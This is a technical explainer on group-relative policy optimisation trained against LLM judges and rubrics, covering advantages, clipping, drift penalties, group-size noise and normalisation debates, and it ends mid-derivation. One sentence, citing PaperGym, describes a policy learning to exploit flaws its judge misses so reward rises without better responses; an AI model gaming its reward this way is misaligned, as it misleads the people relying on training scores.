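# Reward design and credit assignment in group-relative policy optimisation with LLM judges

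## How a judge's scores become a training update

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training large language models. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives a score. The model's weights are then adjusted slightly to make responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced the method for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is now also used for tasks that no program can mark, such as giving medical advice and writing research plans, where the scores usually come from a second language model, called the judge.

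GRPO is now commonly used with LLM judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists nineteen methods that grade or train models against written criteria. Eight of them use GRPO and a ninth extends it. DeepSeek also continues to use GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later family of models, describes how the company trained more than ten specialist models with GRPO, each for a separate domain, and then merged them into a single model.

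### Tokens, policies and gradients

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. Training changes the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine the probabilities.

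In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the weights. The policy's probability for token $t$ is $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add:

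$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward $R(x,y)$ is a single number for the finished response. The goal of training is to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The judge's score cannot be differentiated with respect to the weights $\theta$, as the score is in most neural network training. The judge scores a finished text that was produced by random draws, so its score is not a differentiable function of $\theta$.

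The policy gradient gets round the problem by differentiating the probabilities instead. $J$ is a sum, over all possible responses, of probability times reward, and the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. So

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction in which to move the weights so that the quantity after it grows fastest. In practice one estimates the right-hand side by sampling: let the policy write a response, obtain its reward, and push up the log-probability of each of its tokens in proportion to that reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the whole line of methods up to GRPO from this expression. They note that it holds exactly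 for text generation, since the next situation is always just the old text with one more token on the end.

The estimate is right on average but very noisy. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, for instance, the update still raises the probability of a sampled response that scores 0.2, and better responses pull ahead of it only over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, so that the update lowers the probability of a response scoring below $b$. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this leaves the average gradient unchanged provided that $b$ depends only on the prompt. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so changes in them sum to 0, and they still do when all are multiplied by the same $b$. A well-chosen baseline also greatly reduces the noise. The most common choice is the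 policy's average reward on that prompt, and the difference $R - b$ is the advantage.

### Why GRPO has no value model

Nobody knows that average exactly, so a training method has to estimate it. GRPO modifies an earlier method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI developed on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO later became the standard way to train language models on human preferences. It estimates the average by training a second network, the value model or critic, which reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. If the prediction jumps after a token, that token gets credit for the jump, so PPO can give every token its own advantage.

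Training a language model on human preferences with PPO takes four models, according to Shen and colleagues: the policy, the value model, a reward model that scores complete responses, and a frozen reference copy of the starting policy. The policy and the value model are both trained during the run, and the value model is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* gave two reasons for dropping the value model. It takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token because the reward model usually scores only the last one.

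GRPO drops the value model and instead samples more responses to each prompt. The mean of their rewards estimates what the policy earns on that prompt, so there is no extra network to store or train. Zhou and colleagues describe sampling as drastically more efficient than training a value model. However, the group mean applies to the whole prompt, so GRPO loses PPO's separate estimate for each token.

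In the first GRPO experiments, Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions, using about 144,000 questions and 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. Their experiments compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, not with PPO, so the case for removing the value model rested more on saving computation than on evidence of better results. Training improved the majority vote over many sampled answers but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was right. This suggests that GRPO mostly increased the frequency of good answers the policy could already produce, as one would expect from a method that only reweights the policy's own samples.

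### Where the judge and the rubric come in

The scores in those experiments came from a reward model trained on data that a rule had marked right or wrong. For mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring itself, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Many of the things people want from language models can't be checked this way. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, 2026) considers document search in financial services, where a model rewrites a user's query before searching. The quality of the rewrite is a matter of degree, and only a subject-matter expert can really judge it.

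One way to handle such tasks is to train a reward model to predict human preferences between pairs of responses. This takes a large number of human comparisons, and the model tends to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. An LLM judge needs only instructions, not comparison data. Cameron Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes the usual setups: the judge picks the better of two responses, scores a single response (say from 1 to 5), or scores a response with a good reference answer to compare it to. GRPO needs a score for every response in the group, so scoring responses one at a time is the natural fit. Judges have biases too, such as favouring long answers and text they wrote themselves, and their scores are sensitive to small changes in their instructions.

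The set-up that most concerns GRPO gives the judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for the prompt at hand. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, working from a reference answer. Every criterion carried a label that fixed its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfalls positively, so that a response earns the credit by avoiding the error. The judge then answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earned:

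$$R(x,y) = \frac{w_1 s_1(x,y) + \dots + w_K s_K(x,y)}{w_1 + \dots + w_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. A program that checks a single correct answer is the special case with $K = 1$. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and having it return one rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the judge to weigh the criteria.

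In their runs, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that wrote 16 responses per prompt, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. With one judgment per criterion, the judge gave between 112 and 320 verdicts for each prompt. This signal was strong enough to learn from. On 1,000 held-out medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, a policy trained with a rubric-guided judge scored 35.9%, against 20.4% for one fine-tuned directly on expert answers. GPT-4o-mini also graded the evaluation, so these scores warrant some caution.

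### One training step with four responses

A GRPO step begins with a frozen snapshot of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. For each prompt in a batch, the snapshot generates $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$, where $G$ is the group size. In an example with $G = 4$, the judge checks responses A, B, C and D for accuracy and completeness, weighted equally. A is accurate but incomplete, B and C are complete but inaccurate, and D is neither accurate nor complete.

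Adding the two scores gives each response its reward $R_i$. (Gunjal and colleagues would also divide by the total weight of 2. It makes no difference to what follows.) The group mean $\mu$ serves as the baseline, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards sets the scale:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i - \mu)^2}$$

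The result $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of response $i$. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The standard deviation throughout is the population version, which divides by $G$, as Shen and colleagues define it. Dividing by $G - 1$ instead would give advantages of +0.50 and −1.50 here. The difference shrinks as groups get larger and is about 3% at $G = 16$.

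The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so D's large negative advantage balances the three modest positive ones. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged because $\sigma$ scales by the same factor, which is why dividing by the total weight had no effect. A is the only accurate response of the four, but it receives the same positive advantage as two inaccurate ones because the update uses only the summed scores, which don't show which criteria each response met.

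If all four responses had met exactly one criterion each, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. Sampling and judging such a group takes as much compute as any other, but its rewards give the policy no learning signal. Bansal identifies this as how GRPO stalls when rewards are only pass or fail, since all the responses to an easy prompt pass and all the responses to a hard one fail.

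Next, GRPO copies each response's advantage to every one of its tokens. All of D's tokens carry −1.73, including any sound opening sentence that D happens to share with A. The policy then changes so as to increase the following objective:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{u_{i,t}}{G\,T_i}\right], \qquad u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

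$T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $u_{i,t}$ is the contribution of its token $t$, so the objective averages first over the tokens of a response and then over the group. The symbol $\rho_{i,t}$ stands for the token's probability ratio: the probability under the policy in training divided by the probability under the snapshot,

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

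The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. The last term of the objective penalises drift from the reference model, where $D_{i,t}$ measures the distance from that model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Before the first update, all the ratios equal 1, so apart from the penalty, the gradient is the plain policy gradient with $\hat{A}_i$ in place of the reward. Each token has weight $\hat{A}_i / (G\,T_i)$, so for a given advantage, each token in a longer response has less weight. If A has 100 tokens and D has 300, the gradient pushes each token of D down as strongly as it pushes each token of A up, although D's advantage is three times as large in magnitude.

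Clipping matters when the policy takes several updates from the same batch, because each update moves it further from the snapshot that generated the responses. Suppose the snapshot gave a token in A a probability of 0.10, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The objective increases with the token's probability up to 0.12. Above that, the clipped term is the smaller of the two, so the objective is flat and stops pushing the probability up. For a token in D that also started at 0.10, the downward push stops at 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the two terms, it can still correct a probability that has moved in the wrong direction. If the probability of the token in A has fallen to 0.07, the unclipped term is smaller, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

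Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39, worse than no training, with neither clipping nor a penalty. This is strong evidence for limiting policy changes when training reuses data many times, though the networks were tiny. It applies less directly to GRPO as people often run it. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

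The drift penalty does a different job. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the latest snapshot, and the snapshot itself moves on at every step, so small steps can add up to a long journey. The reference model, typically the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, gives a fixed point to measure from. The measure is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far apart two probability distributions lie. With $q_{i,t}$ for the reference model's probability of the token divided by the current policy's,

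$$D_{i,t} = q_{i,t} - \log q_{i,t} - 1$$

This is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, $q_{i,t}$ is 0.5 and the term is about 0.19. Multiplied by *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, it is less than 0.01, so the penalty is small compared with advantages of 0.58 or 1.73. PPO for language models usually includes the same kind of penalty in the reward. GRPO keeps it separate, so the advantages depend only on the scores.

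After the update the new policy becomes the next snapshot, writes fresh responses to another batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Researchers disagree about much of this procedure, including how well the mean of 8 or 16 rewards estimates the policy's true average and whether to divide by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's open training library, documented in *GRPO Trainer*, makes that division optional. By default, the library also omits the averaging over each response's length, which the documentation describes as a source of bias. It sets $\beta$ to zero by default as well, and the documentation cites studies in which the drift penalty proved unnecessary. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo* offers three ways of computing the advantage and a routine that selects only prompts whose rewards vary. When a rubric has several criteria, the judge can score each one separately or give a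 single overall rating. With separate scores, researchers can add them and then normalise the total, as in the example, or normalise each criterion first. *PaperGym* (2026), a paper on training models to write research plans, objects to giving every token in a response the same reward, which raises the question of how to divide credit among them. It also warns that a policy can learn to exploit flaws the judge misses, so that the reward rises whether or not the responses improve.

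## What a group of a few responses can estimate

A group of 8 responses gives only a rough estimate of how well the policy does on a prompt. If the policy passes half the time, the group mean has a standard error of 0.18, so 5 passes out of 8 would be unsurprising at a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. GRPO still uses that mean as its baseline. Zhou and colleagues argue that it is close to the best possible baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that it errs in a predictable direction and proposes a correction. Both derivations are sound, and the dispute is over what they mean for training.

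### Comparing each response with the others

A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if it does not depend on the response being scored, and the group mean includes that response's own reward. The obvious repair is to compare each response with the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards, the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$. The rewards in the group add up to $R_i + (G-1)b_i$, so dividing by $G$ gives $\mu$, and

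$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) uses this identity to show that the two baselines amount to the same method. In the earlier four-response example, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, D is 1 below the mean of the others, and A, B and C are each 1/3 above it. Multiplying by 3/4 gives the −0.75 and +0.25 in the table. Including a response's own reward in the baseline therefore multiplies the average gradient by a constant, 7/8 at $G = 8$, without changing its direction. A slightly higher learning rate compensates.

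So the baseline is sound on average, but a single update could still be very noisy. Write $v_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the change in the weights that makes response $i$ more likely. Zhou and colleagues showed that the leave-one-out gradient for a prompt is an average over all pairs of responses:

$$\hat g = \frac{2}{G(G-1)} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_i - v_j)(R_i - R_j)$$

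A pair of responses with equal rewards adds nothing to the update. Any other pair moves the policy towards the response with the higher reward and away from the other, in proportion to the difference in reward. Statisticians call this kind of average over pairs a U-statistic, and since 1948 they have had a standard method for splitting its error into uncorrelated parts.

The error here is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true one. Zhou and colleagues bounded its parts, and Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, sharpened the result into an exact formula for a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each:

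$$\text{error} = \frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, which adds noise because a batch covers only some of them. The constant $c_2$ measures the noise from sampling responses, which would remain even if the baseline were the policy's exact average reward on the prompt. The constant $c_3$ measures the extra noise from estimating that average with the other responses. A method with a perfect value function, which returns the exact average, has only the first two terms. The third term shrinks roughly as $1/G^2$, so GRPO approaches the perfect method as the group size $G$ grows.

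With small groups, the noise is already close to that of a perfect baseline. Gong and colleagues measured $c_3/c_2$ on five sets of maths and puzzle problems and found values between 0.91 and 1.01. By the formula, the noise within each prompt is then 13% to 14% higher than with a perfect baseline at $G = 8$, and 6% to 7% higher at $G = 16$. A poor estimate of the average does little harm because an error in the baseline multiplies $v_i$, which averages to zero over the policy's responses, so the error adds some noise but no bias.

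Zhou and colleagues also checked this directly, on 500 arithmetic questions and three versions of a half-billion-parameter model. With 8 responses per question, the error of the GRPO gradient was close to that of the perfect method. With 32 or 64, the two errors were almost indistinguishable, while the error without any baseline was much larger.

The perfect value function in this comparison gives one number per prompt, not one per token as in PPO, so the result doesn't show that GRPO matches a perfect critic of PPO's kind. The claim that the average reward is the best possible baseline also assumes that the squared length of $v_i$ is uncorrelated with the reward. A judge that favours long responses may well violate this assumption, since the gradient of a long response sums over more tokens. The baseline would then still be unbiased, but another one might give less noise.

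### The case that advantages are biased

Yang and colleagues consider only mixed groups, those with at least one right and one wrong answer. They exclude silent groups, whose responses all receive the same reward and so give no learning signal.

Suppose the policy's success rate on a prompt is $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$. In 43% of groups, every response fails. Nearly all the rest have between one and seven successes, and their success rate averages 0.176, so the baseline is too high by 0.076 on average and every advantage is too low by the same amount.

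Their Theorem 1 states this in general for right-or-wrong rewards. Let $A_i = R_i - p$ be the true advantage and $\hat A_i = R_i - \mu$ the estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i - A_i \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p(1-p)\left[p^{G-1} - (1-p)^{G-1}\right]}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

In mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, the advantage estimate is biased downward for hard prompts ($p < 0.5$), upward for easy ones ($p > 0.5$) and not at all at $p = 0.5$. The size of the bias depends on the group size, and errors in these directions are common at the sizes people use. For groups of up to 8, with success rates spread evenly over each range, the estimate is too low in more than 63% of mixed groups when $p$ is below 0.5 and in more than 78% when $p$ is below 0.25. It is always too low when $p$ is below 0.125, because a mixed group of this size has at least one success, so its mean is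 at least 1/8 and therefore above $p$. For easy prompts, the estimate is too high at the same rates over the corresponding ranges above 0.5.

From this Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy learns too little from its rare successes on hard prompts and from its rare failures on easy ones. Their remedy, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's overall success rate, updated after every batch. It then multiplies each advantage by a factor that depends on how the group compares with $C$. With right-or-wrong rewards the factor reduces to

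$$\lambda\, e^{\,C-\mu} \ \text{ for a correct response}, \qquad \lambda\, e^{\,\mu-C} \ \text{ for an incorrect one}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. If the policy usually succeeds 60% of the time and a group has one success in eight, the success counts for 1.6 times as much as before and each failure for 0.6 times as much, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

HA-DW improved results fairly consistently. Adding it to GRPO at $G = 8$ raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.6% to 52.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Over five runs of the smaller model, every benchmark improved by 1.4 to 3.2 points, well beyond the variation between runs. HA-DW made responses somewhat longer, but it still scored 48.0% against 46.5% for GRPO alone when both had the same budget of generated tokens.

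### What the bias amounts to

An average over all responses in mixed groups can hide what happens to the correct and incorrect ones separately. Yang and colleagues derive both. For a correct response in a mixed group,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i \mid R_i = 1, \text{mixed}] = \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}$$

At $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$ this gives 0.79, against a true advantage of 0.90. The entire gap comes from the leave-one-out constant, 7/8, since 7/8 of 0.90 is 0.7875 and the remaining factor, $1/(1 - 0.1^7)$, changes the result only in the seventh decimal place. The constant applies equally to easy and hard prompts, so the learning rate absorbs it. The correct response then has very slightly more than its true advantage, so the gap doesn't mean that a rare success gets too little credit.

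The selection effect applies to the incorrect responses. At $p = 0.1$, an incorrect response has a true advantage of −0.1, but in a mixed group its expected advantage is −0.168, or −0.192 after removing the factor of 7/8, which is nearly twice the penalty it should get. An incorrect response is in a mixed group only if at least one of the other seven succeeds, which happens 52% of the time. Otherwise all eight responses fail and its advantage is zero. The average over both cases is $0.52 \times (-0.192)$, which equals the true value of −0.1.

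So the bias appears when one looks only at mixed groups and disappears when silent groups are counted too. Yang and colleagues say that their estimator is unbiased without this conditioning, but they focus on mixed groups because only those change the weights. However, the gradient is an average over everything the trainer samples, including the silent groups, which contribute zero. Discarding silent groups doesn't change the balance between hard and easy prompts, as long as the trainer replaces them with groups from freshly drawn prompts. A hard prompt's group is then kept less often but produces a larger update when it is kept, and the two effects cancel. Only resampling the *same* prompt until its group is mixed would shift the balance, towards the hard and easy extremes. The runs with HA-DW left silent groups in.

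The theorem is also a poor guide to individual groups because it describes what groups will look like given the true success rate, whereas a trainer has to estimate that rate from a group. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts for which a group of eight had exactly one success or exactly one failure, sampling 128 responses to each prompt. On 72 of the prompts, the rarer outcome was less common than one in eight, as the bias would suggest. On the other 128 prompts, it was at least that common. A group with one success in eight therefore often comes from a prompt that is less hard than it looks, and HA-DW cannot identify these cases because it uses the observed mean.

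The most obvious explanation for the gains is that HA-DW changes how much each prompt counts. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average $v_i$ of correct responses and that of incorrect ones point in opposite directions, because the two cancel when weighted by their probabilities. Multiplying advantages by any positive factor that depends only on a response's own reward and its group's mean therefore changes the strength of the expected direction for each prompt, but not the direction itself. If $C$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, HA-DW raises the expected weight of a prompt by 29% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and by 1% when $p$ is 0.5. (These figures leave out the division by the standard deviation, which also affects the weights.) This reweighting may well be useful. Applying HA-DW only to hard prompts gave 48.2% and achieved most of the full gain.

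Two other results fit this reading better than they fit a bias correction. Doubling the group size to 16 cuts the conditional bias at $p = 0.1$ by about 70%, yet it raised average accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.0%. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) has a different rationale but brings similar kinds of gains. It multiplies the advantages in a group by a power of the group's failure rate, so that prompts the policy already solves count for less. On Qwen2.5-7B at $G = 8$, this raised average maths accuracy from 37.3% to 38.6%. Lowering the learning rate to match the smaller updates gave 37.8%, so the change in step size accounts for some of the improvement but probably not all.

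Step size also complicates the HA-DW results. Yang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every advantage by the same $\lambda$ should make little difference. Yet accuracy was 46.5% at $\lambda = 0.5$, 47.4% at 1.0, 48.7% at 1.3 and 47.3% at 2.0, a spread as large as the reported gain. The cap on gradient size, which does depend on scale, may have been active more often than expected, or some of the difference may be chance.

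A direct test would be to measure each prompt's success rate accurately, say with 128 responses, and use it as the baseline for an ordinary group of eight. If biased advantages were limiting the policy's performance, this change alone should produce most of HA-DW's gains. If it doesn't, the next step is to keep the plain group mean and give each prompt the weight that HA-DW would have given it. According to the error formula, even a perfect baseline removes only about an eighth of the noise at $G = 8$.

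### How many responses to sample

The better-founded worry about small groups is how many of them are silent. For right-or-wrong rewards the probability is

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At $G = 8$, the chance that all responses get the same reward is under 1% for a prompt with $p = 0.5$, 43% at $p = 0.1$ and 66% at $p = 0.05$. The overall share of groups with identical rewards therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Bay and Yearick calculated this share for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, each with the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. It was 44% at $G = 8$, 32% at $G = 16$ and 17% at $G = 64$. When they drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts, 43% had identical rewards, close to the calculated 44%. For about 11% of the problems, the 64 attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

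The share of groups whose responses all receive the same reward also grows as training succeeds, because the policy gets every response right on more prompts. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that resampling these groups until their rewards were mixed gave the fastest progress on the hardest prompts but took 3.5 times as many samples.

Even a mixed group may be too small to give the full update. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average update is smaller than a very large group would give, and the shortfall is greatest when the success rate $p$ is near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group update takes 11 responses at $p = 0.5$ and 69 at $p = 0.05$. With 8 responses, the update reaches 93% at $p = 0.5$ but only 54% at $p = 0.05$. These figures include the silent groups. Without the division, 8 responses give 7/8 of the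 large-group update at every success rate, by the leave-one-out identity.

Larger groups cost more, however, and the responses could go to other prompts instead. With a fixed budget of $N = BG$ responses per update, raising $G$ means covering fewer prompts. In the error formula the first term then grows with $G$, the second stays constant and the third shrinks. Gong and colleagues show that the error is smallest at

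$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$$

Zhou and colleagues had earlier derived $\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$ from their approximate version. Neither expression contains $N$, so a larger budget should go on more prompts rather than larger groups, but the best group size depends on the task. The table applies Gong and colleagues' formula to the ratios they measured at training step 150 and shows the extra error from using a group size other than the best one.

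| Training problems | $c_3/c_1$ | Best $G$ | Extra error at $G=8$ | At $G=16$ | At $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 4 | 20% | 74% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 | 1% | 16% | 134% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 | 0% | 8% | 87% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18 | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 24 | 6% | 1% | 4% |

For the two sets of real maths problems, any group size from 8 to 64 comes within about 10% of the best, so the usual choices of 8 and 16 are fine. Large groups are wasteful on narrow puzzles, where the directions in which different prompts push the policy differ more.

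This flatness makes the best group size hard to find by experiment. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per update, and $G = 32$ did best at most checkpoints, but with five runs per setting, most of the differences were within the noise. In single runs on the harder MATH problems, $G = 64$ did best at two budgets and $G = 128$ did best at the largest.

Gong and colleagues instead estimate the ratio during training, from a small pilot sample that they repeat every 50 steps or so. Because $c_1$ is small and hard to measure, and underestimating it leads to absurdly large groups, their method adds a margin for uncertainty. The method added 7% to 10% to training time. For Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on ten maths benchmarks was 45.1%, against 44.5% for the best fixed size, $G = 64$. That lead is hard to interpret, because $G = 32$ scored about three points below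 both 16 and 64, and no smooth law predicts such a dip. Their results on smaller models, averaged over five runs, are better evidence that adapting the size helps.

Group size also affects which correct answers are reinforced. Plyusov and colleagues point out that a group with both correct and incorrect responses can reinforce common correct answers while missing rare ones. If a policy succeeds half the time and a rare type of correct solution makes up 5% of all its responses, the chance that a group is mixed and lacks that solution is 45% at $G = 2$, 66% at $G = 8$ and 19% at $G = 32$. The risk is lower for very small groups, which often give no learning signal because all their responses receive the same reward, and for large groups, which usually include the rare solution.

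In training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, single-answer accuracy rose steadily with group size, from 36.2% at $G = 2$ to 39.2% at $G = 32$. The chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell from 75.0% at $G = 2$ to 64.1% at $G = 8$, then recovered to 70.1% at $G = 32$. The larger groups used more responses in total, so the runs did not use equal compute. Still, the results suggest that $G = 8$ is a poor choice when variety matters.

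### Graded scores from a judge

Most of these experiments used answers that a program can check, but the leave-one-out identity is arithmetic and holds for any rewards. The U-statistic analysis and the error formula require bounded rewards, such as rubric scores between 0 and 1, and assume that each response's score is independent of the other responses in the group. A judge that scores each response separately meets the independence condition, but one that ranks the whole group at once does not.

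The formulas for silent groups and for the conditional bias need changing when the judge uses a graded scale. If the possible rewards occur with probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots$, all $G$ responses in a group receive the same reward, making the group silent, with probability $\sum_k q_k^G$. For a group of eight, this probability is about 1 in 78,000 with five equally likely rewards, but 43% if 90% of responses receive the same reward. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score therefore loses the advantage of a graded scale.

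Yang and colleagues extend their theorem to any reward between 0 and 1 by assuming that the trainer skips a group unless two of its rewards differ by more than some threshold. The advantages in the remaining groups are biased whenever skipping changes the average group mean. The direction of this bias is certain only when the average reward is very close to 0 or 1 (within 0.0125, for a threshold of 0.1 and $G = 8$). If the trainer skips only exact ties and the judge's scores almost never tie, the trainer keeps practically every group and the bias vanishes.

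Bay and Yearick's group sizes of 11 and 69 do not extend in the same way, because they depend on a right-or-wrong reward's mean fixing its standard deviation. The budget rule does extend, but the measured ratios come from problems with checkable answers, and medical advice or research plans may not give similar ones. The rule also counts only responses. When each prompt needs its own rubric, covering more prompts means writing more rubrics, which favours somewhat larger groups than $G^*$.

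## Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation

Subtracting the group mean does not change the direction of the average update, but dividing by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, does, because it weights each prompt by $1/\sigma$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias, since prompts that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails have a small $\sigma$ and so get extra weight. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both this division and the averaging over each response's length.

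Dr. GRPO changes both the length term and the division by the standard deviation, so its results are weak evidence about the division alone. The main benefit it reports is fewer wasted tokens at similar accuracy, which it attributes to the length term. The case against dividing is mostly mathematical.

### What the division does to right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, so that $\mu = k/G$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Each correct response has an advantage of $(1-\mu)/\sigma$ and each incorrect one has $-\mu/\sigma$. Write $\bar v_+$ and $\bar v_-$ for the average of $v_i$, the change in the weights that makes response $i$ more likely, over the correct and the incorrect responses. Bay and Yearick add up the terms:

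$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i v_i = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar v_+ - \bar v_-) = \sigma\,(\bar v_+ - \bar v_-)$$

Without the division the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update. That is exact in their one-parameter model, where $\bar v_+ - \bar v_-$ equals 1. In a real network the length also depends on how far apart $\bar v_+$ and $\bar v_-$ lie. Leaving that aside, the strength of a group's update at $G = 8$, relative to an even split, is:

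| Correct responses | $\sigma$ | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 66% | 44% |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 87% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 100% | 100% |

Evenly split groups produce the strongest updates with or without division by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, warns that the division makes GRPO "shout loudest" about groups split 7 to 1. The odd response out in such a group gets an advantage of magnitude 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split, but the whole group's update is still smaller.

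In a very large group, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. The undivided update follows the gradient of $p$, so the divided one follows

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

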